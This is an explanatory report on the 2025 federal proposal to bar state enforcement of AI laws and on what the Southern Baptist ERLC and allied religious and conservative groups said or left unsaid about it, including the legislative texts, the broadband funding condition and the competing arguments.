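# The Southern Baptist ERLC and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

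## The ERLC and the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its Washington office lobbies Congress and the White House on abortion, religious liberty, marriage and family, and "human dignity," a category in which it includes artificial intelligence. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a short section that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ERLC wanted many of the bill's other provisions, above all an end to federal payments to Planned Parenthood. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI section.

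### How the ERLC comes to hold a position

Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, with no bishop or synod above them, and the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) cannot tell a congregation what to believe about a bill in Congress. In a 2023 letter to House members, Brent Leatherwood, then the ERLC's president, wrote that the denomination had over 13 million members in roughly 50,000 churches and congregations. Confession and cooperation hold these churches together, and the SBC's *2025 Book of Reports* (2025) calls them the "two rails." The confession is a statement of doctrine called the Baptist Faith and Message, which dates from 1925. The cooperation runs largely through the Cooperative Program, a common fund that dates from the same year and to which churches give voluntarily.

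Most of the ERLC's budget comes from the Cooperative Program, so a church that dislikes the agency's politics can respond by giving less. In 2020, the SBC's Executive Committee commissioned a task force to study whether the ERLC's conduct was affecting gifts, as The Pathway reported in *Task force releases report on Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission* (2021).

A board of trustees elected by the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) oversees the ERLC and chooses its president. The SBC's Organization Manual assigns the ERLC to tell officials and the wider public where the Convention stands on moral and ethical questions. Agencies must treat these assignments as "both directives and restraints," and only a majority vote of messengers, the people churches send to the SBC's annual meeting, can change them.

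According to the ERLC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the agency looks for the Convention's positions in Scripture, the Baptist Faith and Message and the actions of messengers, as its trustees have directed. Messengers act mainly by adopting resolutions. The policy staff draw on these sources to write a yearly federal agenda, which had more than 40 items in 2025. They also publish an agenda on state legislation, but they work on state bills only when a Baptist state convention invites them.

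When messengers have passed a resolution, the ERLC can truthfully tell a senator that the Convention took that position, but not that 13 million people agree. A resolution records the view of the messengers who voted that year and binds no congregation. When no resolution covers a bill, the staff have to apply general principles to it, and the resulting position is their judgment under the trustees' supervision, even if they present it as the Southern Baptist consensus.

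Leatherwood's letter relied on a June 2023 resolution on AI and on an evangelical statement of principles that the ERLC had organized a few years before. The passage he quoted from the resolution urges policymakers to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies." It does not specify whether Congress or state legislatures should do so, which was the question in dispute in 2025.

The agency also had reasons for caution that year. In September 2024 its trustees had affirmed the staff while urging them "to be cautious when addressing controversial political issues," in the words of the Baptist Standard's *ERLC board affirms staff, seeks to 'listen to churches'* (2024). At the June 2025 annual meeting in Dallas, days after the Senate's first rewrite of the AI provision, the ERLC survived what the Associated Press called a challenge to its conservative credentials (2025). That September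 it left the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition whose work had been controversial among Southern Baptists. Signing another group's letter carried risks for an agency in that position, so its associations with other groups are not enough to show that it signed.

### What the House text would have done

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Usually, Congress writes a rule that overrides conflicting state rules. Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments from enforcing AI laws without setting a federal rule to replace them. The ban would have lasted ten years from enactment and covered any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

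States could still have passed AI laws, but few legislatures would have bothered to write laws they could not enforce, as Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who opposed the measure, was her party's senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee.

The ban was broad because of its definitions. An "artificial intelligence system" meant any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part." The definition of an "automated decision system" went further, covering any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision. A decades-old statistical formula for ranking rental applicants would fit that description. Cantwell's list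 of laws at risk includes Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, California's disclosure rules for training data, and the parts of seventeen states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. It also includes states' rules for their own purchases of commercial AI.

The House included two exemptions, one of which covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. Republicans added this exemption shortly before the bill passed, 215–214, on May 22. A committee spokesperson said the late changes mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

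The other exemption is harder to read. It covered a state law that met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to clear away legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits, procurement and the like so that people could adopt AI more easily.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI (design, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on) unless federal law imposed that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on comparable systems without AI.
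- Any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable systems.

A generally applicable law, such as a ban on fraud, covers conduct whether or not AI is involved. Supporters of the moratorium said repeatedly that such laws were safe. Read literally, however, the exemption does not protect a fraud statute, because it joins its conditions with "and" and the first requires that a law's primary purpose be to promote AI. The better defense is that a fraud statute does not regulate AI systems, so the ban does not cover it and it needs no exemption. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made roughly that argument when he told a House subcommittee that states could go on using consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically. He was probably right about what the drafters wanted, but a court would have found little in the text to support that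 reading.

### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act was a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision in such a bill if it has no budgetary effect or if its budgetary effect is incidental to its policy purpose. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes sixty votes. Republicans held 53 seats, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

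The House provision was very vulnerable to such an objection. Its section included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems, but a state's duty to stop enforcing AI laws was unrelated to that money.

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, released a different version of the ban. It amended the statute for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. The new text added $500 million to BEAD, the same amount that the House bill provided for an unrelated purpose, and let recipients spend BEAD funds on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. States that enforced AI laws would be ineligible for the added money.

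The revised Senate provision kept the House's ten-year moratorium, as its full text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows, although Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described it as dropping the moratorium. Subsection (q) repeated the ban almost word for word, replacing "State" with "eligible entity," BEAD's term for a state or territory. Subsection (p) withheld funds from any government that broke the ban. Another clause let the Commerce Department "deobligate," or take back, grants it had already awarded.

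Because a ban on every state still looked like regulation with a budget provision attached, the committee revised the text again. The moratorium became a "temporary pause," though it still lasted ten years. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) linked the new name to the Byrd rule. Text released on June 25 applied the ban only to states that received BEAD money on or after the day the bill became law, so a state could, in principle, keep its AI laws by declining the money. Cruz's office called this an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*.

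How optional the pause was depended on whether the condition applied only to the new $500 million or also to the other $42.45 billion. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, read subsection (p) as covering only the new money. But they saw no such limit on the power to take grants back, so a state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if Commerce took back its grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the pause to get it again.

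Cantwell went further, arguing that the condition could still apply to all of the states' BEAD money because they had not yet passed it on to the companies that would lay the cable. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD funds and an AI disclosure law.

The parliamentarian seems to have shared some of this worry. After clearing the provision, she advised Cruz to rewrite it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The center judged that the resulting June 27 text fixed nearly all the problems it had raised about existing BEAD money. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, still saw the same defect in the version current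 on June 30. They also objected that a ban worded as a prohibition would probably let private companies sue to block state AI laws, and that a company's right to sue is hard to describe as a necessary term of a federal grant to a state.

### What kind of moratorium it was

"Moratorium" is a confusing word here because people also use it for a halt to AI development, which would stop companies from training new models or building the data centers that run them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) uses the word in that sense. The 2025 provision placed no limit on what companies could build.

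The provision also didn't set a federal standard, which would have given companies duties under one national law instead of fifty state ones. It contained no safety test, no disclosure duty, and no agency with new powers over AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless promoted it as "creating a single national standard for AI." Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said at a May hearing that Congress should pass a preemptive federal law before anyone called for a moratorium. The House passed a bar on state enforcement without federal AI rules to replace the state ones. The Senate version also lacked federal rules, and it tied the moratorium to broadband money.

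### One state law under both texts

Suppose a state statute makes it a crime to distribute an AI-made sexual image of a real person without that person's consent, and lets the person sue for damages.

Under the House text, a court would first ask whether the statute regulates AI systems. The state could answer that it regulates people who share images. If the court disagreed because the statute singles out images made with AI, the exemption for criminal penalties would save the criminal half but not the right to sue. Civil liability is on the list of requirements a state may not impose on AI, and a statute written for AI images is not generally applicable. A prosecutor could charge the man who made the picture, but the woman in it could not use the statute to sue him until the ten years were up. The legislature might try to restore her claim by rewriting the law to cover every fabricated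 sexual image, including those made by hand in a photo editor. That would help, though the awkward "and" would still be a problem for the rewritten law.

The June 5 Senate text changes the result because it has no exemption for criminal penalties. The state would have to defend even its prosecutions by arguing that the statute does not regulate AI systems. Cantwell's summary assumes that criminal deepfake laws would survive under both versions, which fits the House wording better than the Senate's. The statutory right to sue would be as vulnerable as before. But the Senate text names "a body of common law" as an example of a generally applicable law, so the victim would have a stronger argument for bringing a common-law privacy claim, which does not depend on how the picture was produced. A state that kept enforcing the statute would risk its broadband grant. Under the June 25 revision, a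 state that took no new BEAD money could have enforced both the criminal penalties and the right to sue, at least on Cruz's reading.

Federal law would have covered part of the loss. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and the ERLC welcomed, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) observed that the act does not let victims sue. The act leaves in place state laws that let them sue, but the moratorium would have suspended those laws.

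## What the ERLC said and signed, and who its allies were

The ERLC is not known to have made a public statement for or against the moratorium or to have signed a letter about it. Groups that share its views on abortion and pornography opposed the moratorium in writing, but the ERLC can't be counted among the opponents without a statement or signature of its own. Its older positions allow only a guess at what it would have said.

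### Its statements about the bill

The ERLC lobbied on the reconciliation bill from the start, and in January 2025 it published a list of pro-life and pro-family policies it wanted in the bill. In February Leatherwood wrote to Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asking them to use the bill to end federal payments to Planned Parenthood. The committee later included the AI section in its text. According to the ERLC's 2025 annual report, the agency also joined letters on Planned Parenthood with the Utah-Idaho Southern Baptist Convention and with Advancing American Freedom, a conservative advocacy group. It signed another letter in favor of a wider tax deduction for charitable gifts.

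After the House passed the bill on May 22, Leatherwood called its passage "a significant step toward establishing a true culture of life," according to *House-passed budget bill defunds Planned Parenthood, affirms many Southern Baptist aims* (Chandler, 2025), an article in Baptist Press, the SBC's news service. The ERLC highlighted five provisions: the end of payments to Planned Parenthood, a larger child tax credit, a refundable adoption credit, a deduction for charitable gifts, and a ban on federal money for gender transition procedures. The article does not discuss AI.

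The bill Leatherwood praised contained the moratorium, and he expressed no reservation about it. This complicates the claim that the ERLC opposed the moratorium. But his silence on a short section about AI is weak evidence that he approved of it, because the bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and he was telling Southern Baptists what had happened to their own requests.

His next statement is even weaker evidence. On June 16 the ERLC (2025) praised the Senate Finance Committee's part of the bill in a press release. The Finance text kept all five provisions with some changes. It set the child tax credit at $2,200, indexed to inflation, compared with $2,500 through 2028 in the House bill. It also let single taxpayers who do not itemize deduct up to $1,000 in charitable gifts, compared with $150 in the House bill. Leatherwood does not mention AI in the release, but the AI provision was in the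 Commerce Committee's text, which he was not discussing.

The Baptist Standard's *Christians divided on budget reconciliation bill* (2025) reported that Trump signed the bill on July 4 and that Leatherwood celebrated because it cut off funding to Planned Parenthood for a year. The Senate had already removed the moratorium by then, so he cannot have been praising the moratorium when he praised the final law.

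The annual report, published in December, has a short passage on AI in which the ERLC welcomed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and pointed pastors to its explainer on the White House's AI Action Plan, which came out after the Senate vote. The ERLC added that it "continues to engage lawmakers about the complex opportunities and challenges AI poses," but did not mention the moratorium.

This omission is more informative than the earlier ones. The ERLC was presenting a year of policy victories to churches that had recently argued over whether to keep the agency, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99–1. If the ERLC had campaigned against the moratorium, it could easily have claimed the vote as a success. The ERLC did write that much of its work on legislation "happens behind the scenes," so a staff member may have raised the subject privately with a Senate office, but there is no public evidence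 that anyone did.

### Supporting a bill while opposing part of it

Praising the bill did not commit the ERLC to supporting the moratorium. Congress holds its final vote on a large bill as a whole, but it drafts and amends the bill section by section, and lobbyists do much of their work at that stage. A group can ask members of Congress to keep one provision and strike another, and it has to choose between them only if both are still in the bill at the final vote.

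The ERLC routinely supports some provisions of a bill while opposing others. It "adamantly opposed" a provision in the Senate's version of the fiscal year 2025 defense bill that would have required women to register for the draft, but it wanted the bill to ban military health coverage of gender transition procedures for minors. Congress dropped the draft provision and enacted the ban, and the ERLC counted both as wins. The ERLC also sends Congress a letter on the spending bills each year that lists the provisions it supports and those that concern it.

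The Baptist Joint Committee for Religious Liberty publicly opposed one part of the reconciliation bill, its tax provision for private school vouchers. The Baptist Standard's *Bill that defunds Planned Parenthood creates vouchers* reported this objection alongside Leatherwood's praise for the House vote. The ERLC could likewise have asked the Senate to drop the AI section and keep the rest. The bill ended up roughly that way, with the moratorium removed and the Planned Parenthood provision enacted.

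### What its earlier positions suggest

The ERLC wanted governments to regulate AI. It wrote in its AI policy brief that human dignity "must be at the center of any AI regulation," and it quoted the messengers' 2023 resolution, which called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with care. The ERLC therefore had reason to dislike a bill that suspended the states' AI rules without supplying federal ones. But neither the brief nor the resolution specifies whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Leatherwood's 2023 letter, which the ERLC (2024) later posted, asked members of Congress to "develop policy solutions."

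The agency had also defended state power on other subjects. *2025 Public Policy Agenda* (Leatherwood and Daniel, 2025) objected to a federal abortion-rights bill partly on preemption grounds, saying that it "eliminates a state's ability to legislate on abortion." It also described two Supreme Court cases in which the ERLC supported a state. In one, the ERLC argued that Texas could make pornographic websites check their users' ages because states have a constitutional responsibility to protect minors from obscene material. In the other, it defended South Carolina's exclusion of Planned Parenthood from the state's Medicaid program. Both states won 6–3.

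Other items in the agenda make it hard to read these as a principled commitment to states' rights. Leatherwood and Daniel supported the Heartbeat Protection Act, which would ban most abortions nationwide after a detectable heartbeat and override the laws of states that allow them. They also backed the Eyes on the Board Act, which would require schools to block social media to receive E-Rate money, the federal subsidy for school internet service. The Senate's AI provision similarly attached a condition to broadband grants, so the ERLC could not easily have objected to that method.

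The ERLC seems to judge a federal override by the laws it would displace. The moratorium put at risk state laws on AI-made sexual images, and the ERLC had just welcomed a federal law on the same abuse, so it probably opposed the moratorium. That can't be stated as fact, because the agency might have accepted a temporary loss of state laws in the hope of a national standard, or decided that messengers had given it no instructions on the question.

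### The religious opponents

The main religious letter against the moratorium came from Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders who work on technology policy. The coalition sent it on June 23 to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers: John Thune, Chuck Schumer, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. It asked Congress to remove the moratorium from the reconciliation bill, drop the broadband condition, and oppose later attempts to restrict what states could do. The coalition said it wanted a strong federal framework that would leave states room to act.

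The ERLC is not among the twelve entries in the letter's signature block. The best-known evangelical signer was Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which represents many evangelical denominations but not the SBC. Other signers included the leaders of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, the Center for Public Justice and Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Abdullah Antepli, an imam at Duke University. Napp Nazworth of the American Values Coalition signed with a note that his organization was listed for identification only, which means his signature did not commit the organization.

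Kim's signature did reflect his organization's position. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) announced in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* that it had joined the letter, and it gave supporters a way to write to Congress. It argued that federal and state governments both have a part in protecting citizens from AI. The statement also rests on the belief that people, not machines, are made in God's image. The ERLC's own writing on AI starts from the same belief, but only the NAE publicly applied it to the moratorium.

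The Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group, is politically closer to the ERLC. Arielle Del Turco, who directs its Center for Religious Liberty, called the provision "completely unjustifiable" in The Washington Stand, the council's news outlet, on June 18. She wanted states to be free to respond to the harm chatbots and image generators do to children and families. Her comment is a public statement by a senior staff member, not a letter to Congress.

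The Catholic bishops had written to Congress about AI on June 9, but their national conference did not sign the Logos & Sofia letter or the two child-safety letters that followed it. Like the ERLC's brief, a general letter about AI ethics is not enough to show that a church body opposed the moratorium.

### The child-safety letters and the conservative split

On June 27, conservative family groups and progressive organizations signed a letter asking the leaders of both chambers to strike the moratorium. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that led the letter with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, counted more than 140 groups as signers. They included two national organizations that often work with religious conservatives: the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against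 pornography. Two state-level conservative groups, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council, also signed, as did the NAACP, Public Citizen and the AFT, a teachers' union.

On June 30, after Cruz and Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with new exemptions, more than 130 organizations sent a second letter asking Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate to reject that version too. The Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Center for Arizona Policy signed again, this time alongside Greenpeace USA and Demand Progress, a progressive group. Neither letter lists the ERLC or any other SBC agency as a signer.

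The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the ERLC both oppose pornography. In June 2025 messengers passed a resolution on banning pornography, based on a draft that Leatherwood had submitted. Despite this agreement, the center signed for itself, not for Southern Baptists.

The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, is also missing from both lists. Tutor (2025) argued against the moratorium on child-safety grounds in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, a June 28 opinion piece in The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded. The piece is evidence of conservative opposition, but it is not a declaration by the foundation.

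These groups had different reasons for working together. Logos & Sofia's members were concerned about workers and local self-government as well as children, and several of their organizations do not belong to the religious right. The family groups focused on sexual exploitation and chatbots' effects on young users. Some of the progressive signers work mainly on consumer protection or civil rights. They could all sign because they were requesting one deletion and did not have to agree on what an AI law should contain.

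The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a conservative group that usually prefers decisions at state level, endorsed the moratorium on June 25, according to The Christian Post's *Group calls for moratorium on AI regulation in Virginia*. Caleb Taylor, its policy director, argued that AI was an exception because of its importance to interstate commerce, national security and competition with China. The institute's endorsement is a good reason not to infer the ERLC's position on the moratorium from the ERLC's defense of state laws on other subjects.

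### The ERLC after the Senate vote

In June 2025, messengers in Dallas voted against abolishing the ERLC. Leatherwood left in July, after the reconciliation bill became law. In September, trustees elected Gary Hollingsworth, a former head of the South Carolina Baptist Convention, as interim president, and he began on October 1. In April 2026, the trustees unanimously chose Evan Lenow as the permanent president. There is no evidence that AI played a part in the Dallas vote or in Leatherwood's departure.

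Hollingsworth was in charge when preemption returned to Congress that autumn, this time as a possible addition to the annual defense bill. On November 24 a coalition called Word & Wisdom (2025) sent Congress a letter against it. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counted 43 faith leaders behind the letter. The NAE and Mormon Women for Ethical Government took part again, and the concerns MacKenzie listed, from the dignity of work to "the boundaries of consent," closely match the wording of the June letter. The signers also included many rabbis, Summer Ingram of the conservative Liberty Counsel Action, and Taylor Hartley, who does not work for the ERLC but is editorial director of 9Marks, a ministry founded by a Southern Baptist pastor.

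The ERLC was lobbying on the same defense bill. In its annual report, the ERLC's account of that work covers abortion, fertility treatment and gender transition procedures but does not mention preemption. AI does appear in the ERLC's 2026 agenda, as printed in Arkansas Baptist News' *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda*. The item has the same title as the ERLC's policy brief, "Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity."

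## The arguments against the moratorium and the replies

The ERLC had argued since 2019 that human dignity requires limits on AI, and it had voiced concern about what chatbots do to teenagers. It is not known to have applied either point to the moratorium, though its allies did. The allies also made three arguments that the ERLC did not make about AI: that the moratorium took authority away from the states, blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place, and used broadband money to coerce them.

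### Human dignity

In April 2019 the ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which has twelve articles, each with affirmations and denials. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including J. D. Greear, then the SBC's president. The signers began from the belief that God created every person in his image, with equal worth. They condemned the use of AI for sexual purposes and asked for human review of any lethal military action that AI makes possible, as well as efforts to look for and reduce bias in AI systems.

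Article 11, on public policy, appears in full in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, an AI guide the agency gave out at the SBC's June 2025 meeting, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. The signers held that governments exist to protect people from harm, punish those who do evil, uphold civil liberties and commend those who do good. They wanted the public to help make AI policy, so that neither AI developers nor governments would decide it alone.

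The 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, matters more to the ERLC's lobbying than the 2019 statement because messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention voted for it. They resolved that human dignity "must be central to any ethical principles, guidelines, or regulations" for AI. The ERLC (2023) announced that the resolution would become the "cornerstone" of its advocacy on AI. It had claimed less for the 2019 statement. In *Nine months later*, it explained that the drafters did not claim to speak for all evangelicals and had left out some issues to keep the document short.

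Together the two documents support this argument:

1. Every person bears God's image and has a worth that does not depend on what he or she can do.
2. Some uses of AI degrade people.
3. Government has a duty to protect people from harm.
4. Government should therefore restrain those uses of AI.

Someone who accepts all of this can still support the moratorium if he expects Congress to do the restraining. Neither document specifies a level of government, and the Bible passages cited under Article 11 do not settle which level should act. The closest, in 1 Peter 2, tells Christians to submit to the emperor and to the governors he sends, but American states do not get their authority from Washington.

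The National Association of Evangelicals helped to close the gap by adding the premise that the states share with Washington the job of protecting people from AI's harms. But a supporter of the moratorium could agree that states have a role and ask them to resume it in ten years. The argument therefore also needs a claim about legislation rather than theology, namely that AI is harming people now and Congress has not protected them.

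The ERLC came close to the association's premise when it wrote about gambling. In their 2025 agenda, Leatherwood and Daniel complained that the gambling industry's marketing faced few state restrictions and no federal ones. They promised to work with Baptists in the states while also seeking federal limits. If the ERLC thought about AI in the same way, it would have wanted both levels of government to act, but it did not write that.

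Supporters of the moratorium could also answer in the ERLC's own terms. The 2019 statement called AI-related advances in medicine expressions of God's "common grace" and urged people to develop technology that relieves suffering. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group led by Grover Norquist, defended the moratorium as necessary for "innovation and human flourishing." If state rules delay a good diagnostic tool, patients are harmed. Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies replied that innovation "should never come at the expense of the family or the human person." The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, included that line in its list of conservative objections. But the two sides would still have to argue about particular laws and what each one prevents.

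### Child protection

Opponents argued that suspending state AI laws would leave children with less protection. People were using AI to make sexual images of children, and chatbots were drawing some young users into harmful conversations. States had begun to pass laws about both, while Congress had done little beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Tutor, the Heritage Foundation analyst, counted 38 states that had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025) called the provision a "Trojan horse" that would end state efforts against AI-driven exploitation. State attorneys general made the same case, and The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans 'Manipulated'* (2025) reported their warnings alongside accounts of chatbots linked to suicides.

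The ERLC also worried about AI's effects on the young. In one scenario in *The Work of Our Hands*, a lonely teenage boy has grown attached to a chatbot and has been discussing sexuality and self-harm with it. The ERLC's researchers found it "deeply disturbing" that companies design AI to imitate human company, and said that policymakers, among others, "must wake up" to the effects on the young. They advised parents and pastors to rely on honest conversation, parental controls, access to the boy's devices and professional help if he needs it, but did not call for legislation at the state or any other level.

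Supporters replied that the laws protecting children would survive. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that its text would not affect states' "tech-neutral" laws, its term for generally applicable ones, including those on child sexual abuse material and children's online safety.

This is a good reply on abuse images, because possessing or distributing them is a crime and the House text exempted criminal penalties. The laws in the 38 states Tutor cites, her most striking figure, were therefore the least at risk under the House version. Her inclusion of age verification is also doubtful, because the Texas law that the ERLC defended in the Supreme Court applies to pornographic sites regardless of the software they use. A site that used AI to estimate visitors' ages might still have tried to argue that the moratorium applied.

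The reply is much weaker for chatbots and social media feeds. Tutor cites New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an addictive algorithmic feed. The act regulates the algorithm itself, so a state could not replace it with a tech-neutral version. A state that wanted to stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm would have the same difficulty. The later Cruz–Blackburn text listed child safety among its exemptions but protected only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that many laws protecting people from AI necessarily burden it.

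### State authority and interstate commerce

The Logos & Sofia coalition argued that the people nearest a community usually understand its needs best, and that states have often tried out policies that Congress later adopted. A federal bar on state AI laws would end those experiments and move decisions away from the people they affect. Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, likewise said, "Let the states experiment." Seventeen Republican governors called the provision "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

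Illinois tried one such experiment in 2008, when it passed a law requiring companies to get a person's explicit consent before collecting biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints. This was years before most politicians were thinking about facial recognition. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, notes that the law led to a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of facial recognition to tag people in photographs.

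The same example supports the other side, because it shows one state's legislature changing what a national company does. Americans for Tax Reform called AI "plainly interstate commerce," which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on June 9 with dozens of state and local chambers. It argued that companies prefer to sell one product nationwide and will build it to satisfy the states with rules, so customers in states that chose to have no rules will get the restricted version too.

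The moratorium's supporters argued that if California's rules determine which AI products a Texan can buy, the Texan lives under a law made by politicians he cannot vote out. This was their best argument, since it appeals to self-government, the value their opponents were defending.

But the interstate commerce argument does not justify a bar as wide as the moratorium. Few opponents disputed that Congress may regulate AI as interstate commerce, but that does not settle whether it should. State laws also differ in how much they affect people in other states. A rule on how a developer trains a model affects all of the developer's customers, while a rule on how a Denver landlord may use a tenant's score mostly affects people in Colorado. A bill aimed at effects across state lines would have suspended only the first kind of rule, but the moratorium covered both.

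### A pause with no federal rules

Supporters of the moratorium promised national standards later, and opponents pointed out that the bill contained none. The moratorium would suspend state rules at once, but Congress might take years to agree on replacements, or never do so, and in the meantime companies would largely set their own limits. The Logos & Sofia coalition wrote that the result would be "silence" instead of order. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Blackburn wanted Congress to pass a children's online safety law and a national privacy law before it blocked the states.

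Article 11 of the 2019 statement is closer to this argument than to any other, because a decade without state or federal rules would leave many decisions to AI developers. The ERLC could have quoted its own statement against the moratorium with little change.

The supporters answered that Congress needed time and that the states were legislating too fast to allow it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced by state and local lawmakers in 2025 and feared a patchwork of conflicting rules. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told Cruz's committee that firms on "a paper-thin budget" cannot. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast." The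 committee also linked the patchwork to competition with China, reasoning that American companies would invest more if they knew what rules to expect.

This argument has some merit. Rules written in a hurry for a technology that changes every few months can easily fail to do what they were meant to do, and when two states' laws contradict each other, a small firm's only option is to leave one of the states.

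These claims were stronger than the evidence for them, though. Most bills fail, so a thousand bills would not become a thousand laws. The Washington Stand gave an estimate of 75 existing laws in 26 states. The chamber also reported that a quarter of small business owners avoided AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues," but the figure came from a September 2024 report, and it measures worry about the law in general more than the cost of conflicting state AI laws. On China, the statements Cruz's committee collected contain no estimate of how much state laws were slowing American companies down.

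A pause also removes a strong reason for companies to ask Congress for a single national law, because they no longer face many different state laws. Americans for Tax Reform offered the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, but the act's history supports the opponents' suspicion. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year moratorium on certain state and local internet taxes, renewed it repeatedly, and made the ban on taxing internet access permanent in 2016. That outcome pleased people who wanted no such tax, but a similar one for AI would have been less welcome to people who expected the moratorium to end in a strong federal law.

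Supporters later asked for something narrower. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity and other groups sought temporary preemption of "certain" state AI laws while Congress worked on a national framework (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*). In March the White House recommended legislation that would combine preemption with federal measures on child protection, intellectual property and other subjects (National Governors Association, *In Summary*). Pairing preemption with federal rules answers part of the 2025 objection, but how fully it does so depends on how strong the rules are.

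### Broadband money

Opponents also objected to the Senate's broadband condition. Rural communities need the internet service the federal government was paying for, they argued, but a state could be sure of keeping the money only by giving up its power to regulate AI. The Logos & Sofia coalition concluded, "That is not policy—it is coercion." The ERLC had itself supported a similar condition on federal money for school internet.

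Cruz's committee replied that the program was optional. Congress routinely attaches conditions to grants, and a state that dislikes the terms can decline.

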